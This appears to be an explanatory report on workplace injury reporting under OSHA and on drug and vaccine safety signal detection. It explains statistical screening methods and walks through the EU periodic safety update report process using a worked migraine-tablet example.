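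Michaels thought that many small and mid-sized employers did not know the rule, and that others expected to lose little by breaking it. In 2016 OSHA raised the basic penalty for an unreported severe injury from $1,000 to $5,000. But an employer that reports late reveals its own violation, and would often have escaped notice by never reporting. Heavier fines for late reports could therefore lead more employers to stay silent unless OSHA also gets better at finding unreported injuries.

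Many workplaces that appear to meet the criteria for filing annual summaries don't file them. Using census data to estimate how many workplaces met the criteria, GAO estimated that 35 per cent of them filed for 2016, 42 per cent for 2017 and 46 per cent for 2018. GAO cautioned that these estimates can't establish who broke the law, partly because the census categories don't match the regulation exactly. The Labor Department's auditors found that an average of 59 per cent did not file for 2016 to 2020, a figure they were still citing in November 2026, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026).

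OSHA can't easily pursue employers that don't file, because it doesn't know for certain which workplaces have to. The requirement depends on headcount and industry, and employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them. OSHA used to check its list by hand but stopped after moving to electronic filing in 2014, because the work took too long. In 2019 it identified nearly 220,000 employers that might have failed to file and sent reminder postcards to about 27,000 of them.

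Employers also choose their own industry label. According to the 2023 audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, some companies with large warehouses may classify them as online retail, where a site with fewer than 250 employees did not have to file injury data. Among the online retailers that had to file, 46 per cent failed to, compared with 16 per cent of warehouses. During the audit period, OSHA inspected 67 Amazon sites under the online-retail label, each with at least 250 employees, and none had submitted injury data.

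The industry rates in this section come from a separate survey of about 200,000 employers run by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Labor Department's statistical agency. The bureau promises those employers confidentiality, so it can't give OSHA the figures for individual workplaces. OSHA can therefore use the survey to see that warehousing is dangerous, but not to decide which warehouses to visit.

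Injuries that an employer leaves off its log are harder to detect than missing summaries. OSHA audited logs in a special programme from 2009 to 2012 and found record-keeping violations at nearly half of the facilities it inspected. Employees who spoke to the inspectors mainly blamed fear of reprisal and company disciplinary programmes. An earlier GAO audit found that inspectors often did not interview workers to verify the records, and health providers told the GAO that they had been pressured to withhold treatment (Claims Journal, 2009).

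Withholding treatment can keep an injury off the record because whether an employer must record it depends partly on the treatment given. If a nurse closes a cut with stitches, the employer must record it, since stitches count as medical treatment. If she closes the same cut with adhesive strips, which count as first aid, and the worker goes back to the same job, the employer does not have to record it.

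### Choosing which sites to inspect

OSHA uses the annual summaries to choose workplaces to inspect under its Site-Specific Targeting program. It calculates each site's DART rate and lists up to about 4,000 of the more than 500,000 sites that have to file. Most listed sites have high rates, but the list also includes some with low rates, some whose rates have risen over three years, and some that should have filed but did not. Software then draws sites from the list at random, and each local office inspects as many as it has staff for. In the round that began in October 2018, OSHA inspected 819 of 3,016 listed sites. In the next round, from December 2020 to December 2022, it inspected 435 of 3,900.

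Because OSHA assigned these inspections at random among dangerous workplaces, researchers could test whether they work. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) compared inspected sites with those that were not inspected. A before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of inspections, because a site that makes the list after an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, whether or not an inspector comes. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the following five years, a fall of 9 per cent. Those figures imply about 27 serious injuries per site over five years without an inspection, or more than five a year.

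The researchers then used machine learning to estimate how many injuries OSHA could have prevented by inspecting different workplaces. If it had chosen those where an inspection would prevent the most injuries, it could have prevented up to twice as many as it did. Choosing those with the highest predicted number of injuries would have done nearly as well. The second method is more useful in practice because a regulator can predict injuries from past data without estimating how each employer would respond to an inspection.

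The larger of the two factories above has the lower injury rate but twice as many injuries, so an inspection that cut injuries by the same percentage at either factory would prevent more at the larger one. A regulator that wants to know which workplace is more dangerous for each worker should rank workplaces by predicted rate. If it has one inspector to send and wants to prevent as many injuries as possible, it should also consider size.

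### Employers who record less

Ranking by reported rates can place a workplace that records all its injuries above a more dangerous one that doesn't. Suppose a foundry has a true rate of 6 but records only half its injuries, while a sawmill has a true rate of 4 and records them all. OSHA would rank the sawmill, with a reported rate of 4, above the foundry, with a reported rate of 3. In a piece published by the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, a University of Pennsylvania researcher argued that targeting by rate alone sends inspectors to many compliant firms and misses dangerous ones with inaccurate logs. The researcher's team proposed looking for other warning signs, such as financial trouble and violations of unrelated regulations, but had not yet tested this hypothesis.

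An employer can gain even more by not filing. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that in an average year OSHA inspected 379 of about 240,000 potential non-filers, or one in 630. A site on the targeting list had about a one in four chance of inspection in the first of the two recent rounds and one in nine in the second. Filing an honest summary can therefore make an inspection many times more likely for a workplace with a bad record. Safety+Health's *Injury and illness rates in warehouses are too high, OIG tells OSHA* reports that Doug Parker, who led OSHA at the time, rejected the audit's conclusions, saying they rested on limited data that ignored "important contextual factors".

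None of these audits measured how much under-recording the targeting itself causes. An ordinary workplace has little chance of being inspected, since there were 435 inspections in two years among more than 500,000 sites, or about one for every 1,200. Few managers would falsify a log to avoid that risk. They probably have stronger reasons to do so because insurance premiums, bonuses and bids for contracts depend on the same figures, and those reasons would remain if OSHA stopped ranking sites.

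The results of Johnson and colleagues also suggest that injury figures can help choose where to inspect despite under-recording. Employers had a reason to under-record because OSHA was already using the figures to choose whom to inspect, yet inspections at sites with high reported rates still prevented injuries. But the study measured injuries mainly through employers' own returns, whose validity Johnson and colleagues examine in an appendix. In such data, a dangerous workplace that hid most of its injuries would look like a poor choice for inspection. The study therefore can't show how many worse workplaces the inspectors missed.

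The 2023 audit criticised OSHA for drawing low-rate sites and non-filers from the same pool as high-rate ones, because this could take inspections away from the most dangerous workplaces. The auditors have a point if the goal is to prevent injuries next year. But if OSHA visited only sites with high reported rates, an employer could avoid these inspections by keeping its reported rate low. Some visits to low-rate sites are worth their cost if the inspector interviews workers and compares the log with medical records, a step GAO found inspectors often skipped. Compensation claims would be a cheaper check, as the Massachusetts study showed, but OSHA officials said not every state makes them readily available.

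## Finding patterns that no single case shows

An injury rate based on six or twelve cases, like those of the two factories, can double from one year to the next by chance. Whoever monitors such counts must decide how large a rise should trigger an investigation. Lowering that threshold catches more real deterioration but wastes more time on chance rises. Pooling counts from many firms eases this trade-off, which is the main statistical argument for summarizing cases together.

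### Why pooled counts detect more

Suppose ten firms run the same kind of machine, and each expects 2 failures a month. If failures occur independently and at a steady average rate, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly *k* failures in a month when the average is λ:

P(*k*) = e^(−λ) × λ^*k* ÷ *k*!

One of the firms investigates whenever it has 5 or more failures in a month. It normally averages 2 failures a month (λ = 2), which gives a 5.3 per cent chance of a false alarm. Then a supplier ships a bad batch of parts, and the average doubles to 4. The chance of 5 or more failures is still only 37.1 per cent, so in most months the firm doesn't investigate.

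If all ten firms send their counts to a regulator, the regulator expects 20 failures in a normal month and 40 after the bad batch. It can set its alarm at 28 and get almost the same rate of false alarms.

| | Expected in a normal month | Alarm at | False alarms | Detection if the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 2 | 5 or more | 5.3% | 37.1% |
| Ten firms pooled | 20 | 28 or more | 5.2% | 98.1% |

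Pooling helps because chance variation grows more slowly than the count. The standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its average, so it is about 1.4 for one firm and 4.5 for all ten. The bad batch adds 2 failures to one firm's count, or 1.4 standard deviations, but it adds 20 to the pooled count, or 4.5 standard deviations. A single firm could detect the batch just as reliably by adding up ten months of its own failures, but it would be using the bad parts meanwhile.

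Separate alarms at ten firms are a poor substitute for one pooled alarm. After the bad batch, at least one firm would raise an alarm in 99 per cent of months. But at least one would also do so in 42 per cent of normal months, so the regulator would soon stop paying attention.

This assumes that the firms' incidents share a cause. If only one firm received the bad parts, the pooled average would rise from 20 to 22, and the regulator's alarm would go off 12 per cent of the time. The firm's own alarm would go off three times as often. An analyst therefore needs each firm's figures as well as the total.

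Even data from a whole country can include too few cases to assess a very rare harm. *First-dose ChAdOx1 and BNT162b2 COVID-19 vaccines and thrombocytopenic, thromboembolic and hemorrhagic events* covered 2.53 million people in Scotland who had received a first dose of the AstraZeneca or Pfizer vaccine. The researchers found 19 cases of a rare clot in the veins that drain the brain, 6 of them after vaccination. They judged this too few to conclude anything reliably except that any risk was extremely small.

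### Observed against expected

The ten firms knew their normal failure rate. With a medicine, some patients would have fallen ill anyway, and the analyst has to estimate how many. In an observed-to-expected analysis, the expected number is

expected cases = people exposed × length of the risk window × background rate.

The risk window is the time after a dose in which the product could plausibly cause the harm, and the background rate is how often the illness occurs in people who haven't had the product. Suppose 10 million people receive a vaccine, the risk window is 42 days, and the illness normally affects 2 in 100,000 people each year. Ten million people followed for 42 days make about 1.15 million person-years, so about 23 cases would be expected even if the vaccine had no effect. If the manufacturer has received 30 reports, the ratio of reported to expected cases is 30 ÷ 23, or 1.3,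 which could easily be due to chance.

But the 30 includes only the cases that doctors reported, while the 23 includes all cases, reported or not. If doctors report half of the cases, the true ratio is 2.6, and if they report a quarter, it is 5.2. The 30 reports are therefore compatible with anything from no effect to a fivefold risk.

European regulators relied heavily on this method for COVID-19 vaccines. *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool* (Serradell, Fretta and colleagues, 2025) describes what EMA required of manufacturers. For at least the first year, each company sent a monthly safety summary, covering data up to the last day of the month and due on the 15th of the next. The summaries had to include observed-to-expected ratios for a list of illnesses chosen in advance. Companies recalculated the ratios assuming that only 50 or 25 per cent of cases had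 been reported to them, and again with other risk windows and background rates. In early 2021 some reports covered 45 illnesses with about 300 ratios, and by the end of 2023 some companies were producing more than 600.

Serradell and colleagues then checked the 2021 minutes of EMA's safety committee and found that all the signals it took up had begun with individual cases reported to a company or regulator, and none with these ratios. When a ratio was high, further assessment never confirmed that the vaccine was the cause. Serradell and colleagues all worked for vaccine manufacturers, which had to do the calculations and presumably had an interest in doing fewer. However, EMA publishes the committee's minutes, so anyone can check the claim about them.

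The method at first missed a problem with myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Myocarditis was on the list from the start, but its overall ratio was not elevated. Israel's health ministry noticed cases in young men shortly after they had received the Pfizer vaccine. These few case reports suggested where to look, and when companies calculated ratios by age and sex, they found a clear excess in younger people, particularly males, after the second dose. Young men were a small part of the vaccinated population, so their extra cases had not noticeably raised the overall ratio.

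### Comparing reports with other reports

According to *Challenges in Assessing COVID-19 Vaccines Safety Signals*, statisticians developed disproportionality analysis, which doesn't require a count of users, because the number of people who take a medicine is usually unknown. It compares the share of a drug's reports that mention a given reaction with the share for all other drugs in the same database. The most common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR).

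| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | *a* = 20 | *b* = 380 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 500 | *d* = 49,500 |

PRR = [*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* ÷ (*c* + *d*)]

In an invented example, liver injuries make up 20 of a drug's 400 reports, or 5 per cent. For all other drugs they make up 500 of 50,000, or 1 per cent, which gives a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 5. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3.2 to 7.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Analysts commonly flag a drug-reaction pair if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and the result is statistically significant.

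A drug's PRR for liver injury depends partly on how many reports the drug receives for other reactions, so a PRR of 5 doesn't mean that the drug makes liver injury five times as likely. If patients sent in 600 more reports, all of nausea, liver injuries would fall to 20 in 1,000 reports and the PRR to 2, even though the drug caused as many liver injuries as before. For the same reason, a drug that causes many different reactions can look safe for each of them.

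Statisticians have proposed several alternatives to the PRR, but the choice between them seems to matter little. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* summarises research by PROTECT, a European consortium, which found that for a given threshold, analysts can pick the measure that is easiest to use. The threshold determines how early they find signals and how many false ones they have to check. Calculating the measure separately by age group and country also improved performance, as one would expect from the myocarditis case.

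### What zero reports prove

A company that has received no reports of a harm may be tempted to conclude that the risk is zero. Suppose each patient has a probability *p* of the harm. The chance that none of *n* patients suffers it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest risk that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

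Under the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in *n* cases, we can be 95 per cent confident that its risk is no more than about 3/*n*. The approximation is good when *n* is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, who were claiming zero deaths and even zero complications for new keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can be 95 per cent confident that the risk of death is no more than about 1 per cent. Similarly, a drug trial with 3,000 patients and no liver failures can't exclude a risk of 1 in 1,000, which would mean a thousand liver failures among a million users.

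The rule assumes that the event would have been recorded if it had happened. That is reasonable for a death on the operating table but seldom for events that are reported voluntarily. If a fraction *u* of events goes unreported, the upper limit becomes 3 ÷ [*n* × (1 − *u*)]. For example, if 30,000 patients take a drug and nobody reports a seizure, the rule gives an upper limit of 1 in 10,000. If doctors report only one seizure in ten, the limit is 1 in 1,000. If *n* is unknown, as it is for companies that no longer have to tell NHTSA about months without crashes, zero reports give no upper limit.

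The upper limit is not an estimate of the risk either. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using it as one to be cautious can lead to bad decisions later. Suppose an established operation kills 1 patient in 1,000, and surgeons have tried a new one on 100 patients without a death. The new operation's upper limit is 3 per cent, thirty times the established operation's death rate. A hospital that treated this as the likely risk would reject the new operation only because few patients had undergone it. They recommend combining the data with what else doctors know about the operation.

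### How totals mislead

Under-reporting lowers a rate and an observed-to-expected ratio by the same factor, but it can leave a PRR unchanged. If doctors report half as many reactions of every kind, the drug in the example has 10 liver injuries in 200 reports, and the share is still 5 per cent. Under-reporting distorts the PRR when people report some reactions more readily than others.

Publicity, which could double the migraine tablet's observed rate without any extra injuries, has this effect. If it doubles only the drug's reports of liver injury, *a* rises to 40 and the PRR to 9.5. Serradell and colleagues point out that constant news coverage during the pandemic reminded people to report reactions to COVID-19 vaccines, and that some countries actively asked vaccinated people for reports while others waited for them. The usual assumption that most reactions go unreported may therefore have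 been wrong for these vaccines, but nobody could say by how much.

Duplicates inflate counts, and a few can be enough to cross a threshold of three cases. EudraVigilance, the European database of suspected reactions to medicines, held 31.3 million reports about 17.9 million cases at the end of 2025, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Most of the difference is legitimate, since a case can have an initial report and several updates. But in 2025 EMA also assessed 202,820 pairs of cases that looked like duplicates. Some duplicates come from companies trying to help. Citeline's *Pharma's Well-Intentioned 'Improvements' To ICSRs Causing Problems In EudraVigilance* reports that drug makers were downloading existing reports and resubmitting "improved" versions with no new information from the doctor or patient.

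A change in who uses a product can change the overall injury rate even if nobody's risk changes. Suppose a drug injures 1 in 10,000 younger patients and 10 in 10,000 older ones. If four-fifths of the users are young, the overall rate is 2.8 per 10,000. If four-fifths are old, it rises to 8.2. Vaccination campaigns went through such shifts within weeks. *Association of COVID-19 vaccines ChAdOx1 and BNT162b2 with major venous, arterial* describes how England started with care home residents, then moved on to people aged 80 and over and to front-line health and care workers. Comparing one month's report with the next could therefore mislead, and late reports added to the problem, because a case that arrived in May might concern a dose given in March. Some vaccine makers persuaded regulators to accept cumulative totals instead, but at least one had to keep producing monthly ratios for almost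 a year.

Disproportionality analysis has another weakness, called masking, in which reports about one product hide a problem with another. If the database containing the drug with a PRR of 5 also included 5,000 reports about an old medicine known for liver damage, 2,000 of them liver injuries, then liver injuries' share of reports for all other drugs would rise from 1 to 4.5 per cent. The first drug's PRR would fall to 1.1, and analysts would no longer look at it, even though its own reports had not changed.

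A surge of reports about one product can hide possible signals about others, as happened with COVID-19 vaccines. Montes-Grajales, Garcia-Serna and Mestres (2023), in *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the spontaneous reporting and signal detection*, found that reports solely about these vaccines made up 49.2 per cent of the 2021 entries in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database. They ran the same screening on VigiBase and databases from the United States and Japan, with and without those reports. The screening flagged 433 drugs for swollen lymph nodes without the vaccine reports, but only 258 with them. The American database was almost unaffected because the United States keeps vaccine reports in a separate system. Most flags don't point to real harms, and the study does not establish how many of the 175 lost ones did.

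Lawsuits may distort the comparison too. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* examined American reports of bone death. As a check, the researchers included 34 drugs that they did not expect to cause it. These should have scored about 1 on a measure similar to the PRR, but their median score was 0.16. Two groups of drugs, treatments for weak bones and HIV medicines that were the subject of lawsuits, accounted for 58 per cent of all cases and had inflated the comparison group. Removing them raised the median only to 0.38, so other drugs were masking the harm as well. This may be an extreme case. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* cites earlier research which found that important masking is uncommon in large databases and mostly limited to rarely reported reactions.

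Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. The single firm with a 5.3 per cent chance of a false alarm each month has a 48 per cent chance of at least one in a year. Raising its threshold from 5 failures to 7 would cut the yearly chance to about 5 per cent, but the firm would then detect a doubled rate in only 11 per cent of months. Because the regulator's pooled count is larger, it can raise its threshold from 28 to 33, with about the same yearly chance of a false alarm, and still detect a doubled rate in 88 per cent of months.

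The vaccine makers' 600 ratios had the same problem. If each had a 5 per cent chance of looking high by accident, a report would contain 30 false alarms on average. Assessors have to sort these out by hand. In 2025 EMA reviewed 1,201 potential signals, about two-thirds of them from screening EudraVigilance and most of the rest from scientific literature. It closed 894 as not worth pursuing and sent 33, about one in 36 of those reviewed, to its safety committee.

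### Whether screening finds harms earlier

The best-known test of statistical screening in Europe is *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010), a study that Yolanda Alvarez led at EMA. Alvarez and her colleagues listed the 532 reactions that regulators had added to the product information of 191 medicines between September 2003 and March 2007, and kept the 405 that were medically important. They then used EudraVigilance to find when a simple rule would have flagged each reaction, and compared that date with when existing methods had raised it. The rule flagged a reaction once it had at least three reports and the lower end of the PRR's 95 per cent confidence interval was above 1.

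| Result of screening | Reactions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged earlier than by existing methods | 217 | 53.6% |
| Flagged later | 79 | 19.5% |
| Not flagged during the study | 109 | 26.9% |

When screening flagged a reaction earlier, it did so by an average of 2.45 years. Somebody would have had to evaluate 1,561 flags to get these early warnings, or 7.2 for each reaction caught early. That seems a small amount of work for two years' warning of a serious harm. The researchers looked into the 188 reactions that screening had flagged late or not at all, and found a clear explanation for all but 77. They concluded that regulators should use screening in addition to existing methods.

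The gain of 2.45 years is probably a best case, because the researchers knew which flags would turn out to be real. An assessor in 2004 would have seen each one among hundreds of others, perhaps supported by only three reports with little detail, and might well have set it aside. The study also can't show how many harms both approaches missed, because its list contained only reactions that regulators eventually recognised.

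Periodic safety update reports (PSURs) were an important part of the existing methods. Ebbers and colleagues cite Alvarez's finding that 64 per cent of a selection of reactions could be traced back to PSURs. Screening therefore probably outperformed PSURs in many cases, which supports EMA's advice not to rely on them to detect new concerns.

Later work has tried to improve the screen by adding information from the reports. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs VigiBase, developed a score called vigiRank (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017, *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance*). Besides disproportionality, it reflects how complete and recent the reports are, how many countries they come from, and whether they include a written account of what happened. In tests on past data, it did better than disproportionality alone. Still, no algorithm seems to be best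 everywhere. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* cites a comparison across several databases in which greater sensitivity often meant more false alarms, and accuracy declined the longer a drug had been on the market and as reports about it accumulated.

### What one case can show

Totals can suggest that a product causes a harm, but they rarely explain how. A detailed account of one patient sometimes can. In February 2021, several groups of doctors described patients who had developed blood clots in unusual places, such as the veins of the brain and abdomen, after the AstraZeneca vaccine. The patients also had very few platelets, the cells that help blood to clot, although a shortage normally causes bleeding. Doctors had seen this combination before as a rare reaction to the blood thinner heparin, but these patients had not received it. The probable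 cause was an immune response to a protein called platelet factor 4.

By 21 March, EMA had counted 62 cases of clots in the brain's veins and 24 in the abdomen after 25 million doses, according to *Thrombosis and thrombocytopenia after vaccination against and infection with SARS-CoV-2 in Catalonia*. A count of all blood clots after vaccination would have mixed these 86 cases with far more ordinary ones. Analysts learned from the detailed cases which clots to count, and doctors learned of an antibody to test for.

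If the Lisbon patient's liver recovers when she stops taking the migraine tablet (a positive dechallenge) and the injury returns when she starts again (a positive rechallenge), that is much stronger evidence against the tablet than the timing of the first injury alone. A total of liver injuries does not record these events, and some databases omit the narratives that would. *Potential association of cluster headache with certain COVID‐19 vaccines* found 2,275 reports in VigiBase, where 564 were expected, but used a French national database to examine what had happened to patients because VigiBase held the French cases without narratives.

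Knowledge of mechanism can also end an investigation. Regulators rejected a signal that two arthritis drugs, adalimumab and infliximab, might cause brain tumours, partly because the drugs' molecules are so large that they are unlikely to pass from the blood into the brain. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* (Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues, 2018) describes this case and examines 172 signals that EMA's safety committee assessed between 2012 and 2016. The committee changed the product information in 73 per cent of cases when the assessment discussed a mechanism, compared with 39 per cent when it did not. The rates were similar with and without disproportionate reporting, at 56 and 60 per cent respectively.

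These figures describe what persuades a committee, which isn't quite the same as what is true. Insani and colleagues counted a mechanism even if it was only a hypothesis, and experts can usually propose one. The comparison also understates the contribution of statistics, because many of the signals had reached the committee through screening. Even so, 43 per cent of the signals that led to a change rested on case reports alone, with no trial or population study.

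## How a medicine's periodic report is written and assessed

On 30 June, the maker of the migraine tablet knows of twelve liver injuries, nine in patients who also took the same antibiotic. It has 70 days to explain them in its periodic safety update report (PSUR), and European regulators then have up to 201 days to assess the report and act on it. The company must keep sending individual reports during this time. If a hospital in Porto tells it of another liver injury on 20 July, it has 15 days to send that case to regulators.

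### The list that sets the dates

EMA, rather than the company, sets the reporting frequency, data lock point and submission deadline for each active substance, and publishes them in its list of EU reference dates. The reference date is the day a medicine containing the substance was first authorised in the EU. The list is legally binding and overrides both the standard schedule and any frequency written into a product's licence.

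EMA updates the list every month, and changes take effect six months after publication. A company can ask for a different date or frequency, but only to protect public health, to avoid duplicate assessments or to match the dates used elsewhere in the world.

Shared dates matter most for older substances, which many companies may sell. A substance that needs only a national assessment is not on the list, and the national regulator sets how often its reports are due.

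### What the company writes

EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VII* (2013) sets out the contents of a PSUR, following the ICH format. A company normally writes one report for all its products with the same active substance, even if it sells them under different names. The table shows how the sections might look for the migraine tablet, assuming it went on sale the previous July.

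| Sections | Contents | The tablet's report |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Where the medicine is authorised, safety actions anywhere in the world, changes to its known effects | No country has restricted it |
| 5 | Exposure and patterns of use | 400,000 patient-months since January, 600,000 in total |
| 6 | Tables of reactions | 12 liver injuries since January, 18 in total |
| 7–14 | Trials, other studies, laboratory work, literature, late information | The liver injury from Porto |
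| 15–16 | Signals and risks | The possible interaction with the antibiotic |
| 17–18 | Benefits, and benefits weighed against risks | Migraine relief against rare liver injury |
| 19 | Conclusions and proposed actions | A warning in the leaflet |

Like CIOMS, EMA accepts sales figures as a measure of exposure only as a last resort. It also expects the company to use the same method in each report. Suppose the tablet's maker switched from sales to prescription records, and its exposure estimate fell by a quarter. The calculated injury rate would rise by a third even if the number of injuries stayed the same. The report that introduces a new method must therefore give estimates from both the old and new methods.

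The company should also break down exposure by age, sex, dose and region where it can, and by any group that a signal concerns. Suppose pharmacy records show that people taking the antibiotic account for 10 per cent of the tablet's use, or 40,000 patient-months. Nine injuries among them make a rate of 22.5 per 100,000 patient-months. The other three injuries occurred over 360,000 patient-months, a rate of 0.8 per 100,000. The rate is 27 times as high with the antibiotic, so the nine injuries cannot be explained by most of the tablet's users taking the antibiotic anyway.

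The company still can't tell from the comparison whether the combination is dangerous or the antibiotic harms the liver by itself. To find out, it needs the injury rate among people who take the antibiotic without the tablet. The trials before approval may not help much. ICH's *Periodic Benefit-Risk Evaluation Report (PBRER) E2C(R2)* (2012) points out that trials often exclude patients who need other drugs for other illnesses.

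The PSUR must list every signal that the company was still evaluating at the data lock point or had finished evaluating since the last report. When it finishes an evaluation, the company either refutes the signal or classifies the harm as a potential risk, if there is reason to suspect the medicine, or an identified risk, if there is enough evidence that the medicine causes it.

EMA's *Explanatory Note to GVP Module VII* (2026) describes common problems with these evaluations. Some companies mentioned deaths without further explanation, which led to a series of questions from assessors. Others may search their databases too narrowly and miss cases, because doctors can use different names for closely related conditions, such as juvenile idiopathic arthritis and Still's disease. EMA also reminds companies that they can't exclude a case merely because the reporting doctor thought the medicine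 was not to blame. In the tablet's case, a doctor who had seen one patient might well have blamed the antibiotic.

The section on benefits is usually short because regulators accepted that the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks when they authorised it, and they assume this still holds at the start of each interval. The company needs to argue the point in detail only when important new evidence suggests that the medicine is more dangerous or less effective than regulators thought.

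### Why a report needs both interval and cumulative data

The tables of reactions from ordinary use give one count for the reporting interval and another for the whole period since the medicine was first approved. A problem that is clear in one count can be missed in the other. Suppose the tablet's first four reports contain these figures for liver injuries and for a rare nerve disorder, with rates per 100,000 patient-months.

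| Half-year | Patient-months | Liver injuries | Liver rate, interval | Liver rate, cumulative | Nerve disorder, interval | Nerve disorder, cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 400,000 | 12 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 400,000 | 12 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 400,000 | 24 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2 | 7 |

In the fourth half-year the liver injury rate doubles, but the cumulative rate rises only from 3.0 to 3.9 because it includes a million earlier patient-months. For a medicine on sale for ten years, the same doubling would barely change the cumulative rate.

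For the nerve disorder, the interval figures are the misleading ones. Suppose the disorder normally affects 0.15 people per 100,000 each month. If the tablet had no effect, one would expect 0.6 cases in 400,000 patient-months. Two or more cases would occur by chance in about 12 per cent of such half-years, and no single periodic report looks alarming. Over all four half-years, however, one would expect 2.1 cases, and the company has received 7. The probability of seven or more cases by chance is about 0.6 per cent.

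Successive reports don't always add up this neatly. Companies merge duplicate cases and revise old ones when more information arrives, so the new cumulative total may differ from the old total plus the latest interval's count. EMA wants companies to explain discrepancies that could change a conclusion, but smaller ones are a normal result of keeping a database up to date.

Separating interval data from cumulative data also lets regulators on different schedules use much of the same material. According to the ICH guideline published by EMA, one regulator can receive six months of interval data and another twelve, both with the same cumulative data. American rules are harder to accommodate because they include quarterly reports, and the ICH format is intended for intervals of at least six months. FDA's *Providing Postmarketing Periodic Safety Reports in the ICH E2C(R2) Format* (2016) explains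 how companies can use the international format for their American reports.

If the tablet's maker is running clinical trials, for example in patients with cluster headache, it also writes a yearly development safety update report. The company can align this report's dates with the PSUR's and use some sections in both. Trials have a known number of patients and usually a comparison group, so analysts can compare rates directly and depend less on a doctor's opinion of each case. The PSUR's tables of trial data therefore cover serious events in patients who received a placebo or another drug, as well as in those who received the medicine.

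### From the report to a decision

In the EU single assessment, regulators review all the PSURs for one active substance together, whichever companies wrote them. If at least one of the products has an EU-wide licence, EMA's safety committee appoints one of its members as lead assessor, called the rapporteur. If all the products have national licences, a member state leads the assessment.

Suppose the tablet has an EU-wide licence and its assessment starts on 24 September, about two weeks after the submission deadline. The latest dates would be as follows.

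| Day | Step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assessment starts | 24 September |
| 60 | Lead assessor's preliminary report | 23 November |
| 90 | Comments from the company and committee members | 23 December |
| 105 | Lead assessor's updated report, if needed | 7 January |
| 120 | Safety committee's recommendation | 22 January |
| 134 | Opinion of EMA's main committee on human medicines | 5 February |
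| Up to 67 days later | European Commission's decision | 13 April |

The company has only 30 days to answer the preliminary report, and the assessor has 15 days to evaluate its answers. EMA's *Questions & Answers on Periodic Safety Update Report (PSUR) Single-Assessment (PSUSA)* (2026) therefore advises assessors to ask only questions that could lead to regulatory action or affect the balance of benefits and risks, and to postpone many larger reviews until the next PSUR.

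EMA also tells assessors to focus on the data the company provides. It does not expect them to search the literature or EudraVigilance routinely, or to check the company's case counts against their own. Comparing counts would achieve little because the databases differ and may have different cut-off dates. But an assessor who relies on the company's analysis will struggle to notice what the company has missed. If the tablet's maker had overlooked the antibiotic, the assessor would have seen twelve liver injuries in a table that did not show what else the patients were taking.

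Assessors can ask for a list of the individual cases, but companies don't routinely include one, and EMA discourages requests without a specific justification. EMA says the summary tables contain too little detail to judge whether a medicine caused a reaction. Regulators rely on inspections to check the company's own database. An assessor who seriously doubts a report's quality can refer the matter to the inspectors.

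The safety committee can recommend that regulators maintain, vary, suspend or revoke the licence. A variation changes the licence's terms, such as the information for doctors and patients. The committee can also ask for a safety study, closer monitoring or a different reporting frequency. If it recommends maintaining the licence unchanged, the procedure ends on day 120. Otherwise the recommendation goes to EMA's main committee on human medicines, which must give scientific reasons if it disagrees. The European Commission then makes a binding decision.

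A company can ask to defend its product in person if the proposed action is severe, such as suspension, a lower recommended dose or a new group of patients who must not take the medicine. If it strongly disagrees with the updated report, it has two working days to say so and request a hearing. Committee members who disagree with the majority can have their reasons included in the recommendation.

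The amount of evidence the committee needs depends partly on how many people have used the medicine. EMA advises assessors to ask for more evidence when exposure is high, such as additional cases with a suspected causal link. This is reasonable because, among millions of users, many will fall ill by coincidence. But EMA accepts that a single well-documented case can justify action if it definitely shows that the medicine caused the harm.

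The likely outcome for the tablet is a variation that adds a warning about the antibiotic. The antibiotic's leaflet may need one too, but its manufacturers took no part in the assessment. If the antibiotic has an EU-wide licence, EMA contacts the company. If it has national licences, a coordination group of national regulators publishes the finding in its minutes, and each manufacturer has to raise it with its own regulator. A small manufacturer could easily miss the notice.

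By 13 April, more than thirteen months have passed since the Lisbon doctor's report. The company's next PSUR, with data up to 31 December, was due on 11 March, so the company had to submit it before the Commission decided on the previous one. Regulators would use faster procedures for a clear danger to patients.

The assessment can restrict how doctors use a medicine but can't approve new uses. A finding that the balance of benefits and risks is unchanged means only that the new data gave no reason to change the earlier judgement, not that the assessors endorse every existing use.

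### Old medicines with many national licences

The single assessment is harder for substances with national licences. Suppose twenty companies sell an old blood-pressure drug across the EU, each country's regulator approved the leaflets separately over several decades, and the Spanish leaflets warn of kidney damage but the Polish ones don't. If the latest PSURs contain enough evidence of kidney damage, the safety committee can recommend one warning for all the products in the assessment, including those that already have a similar one.

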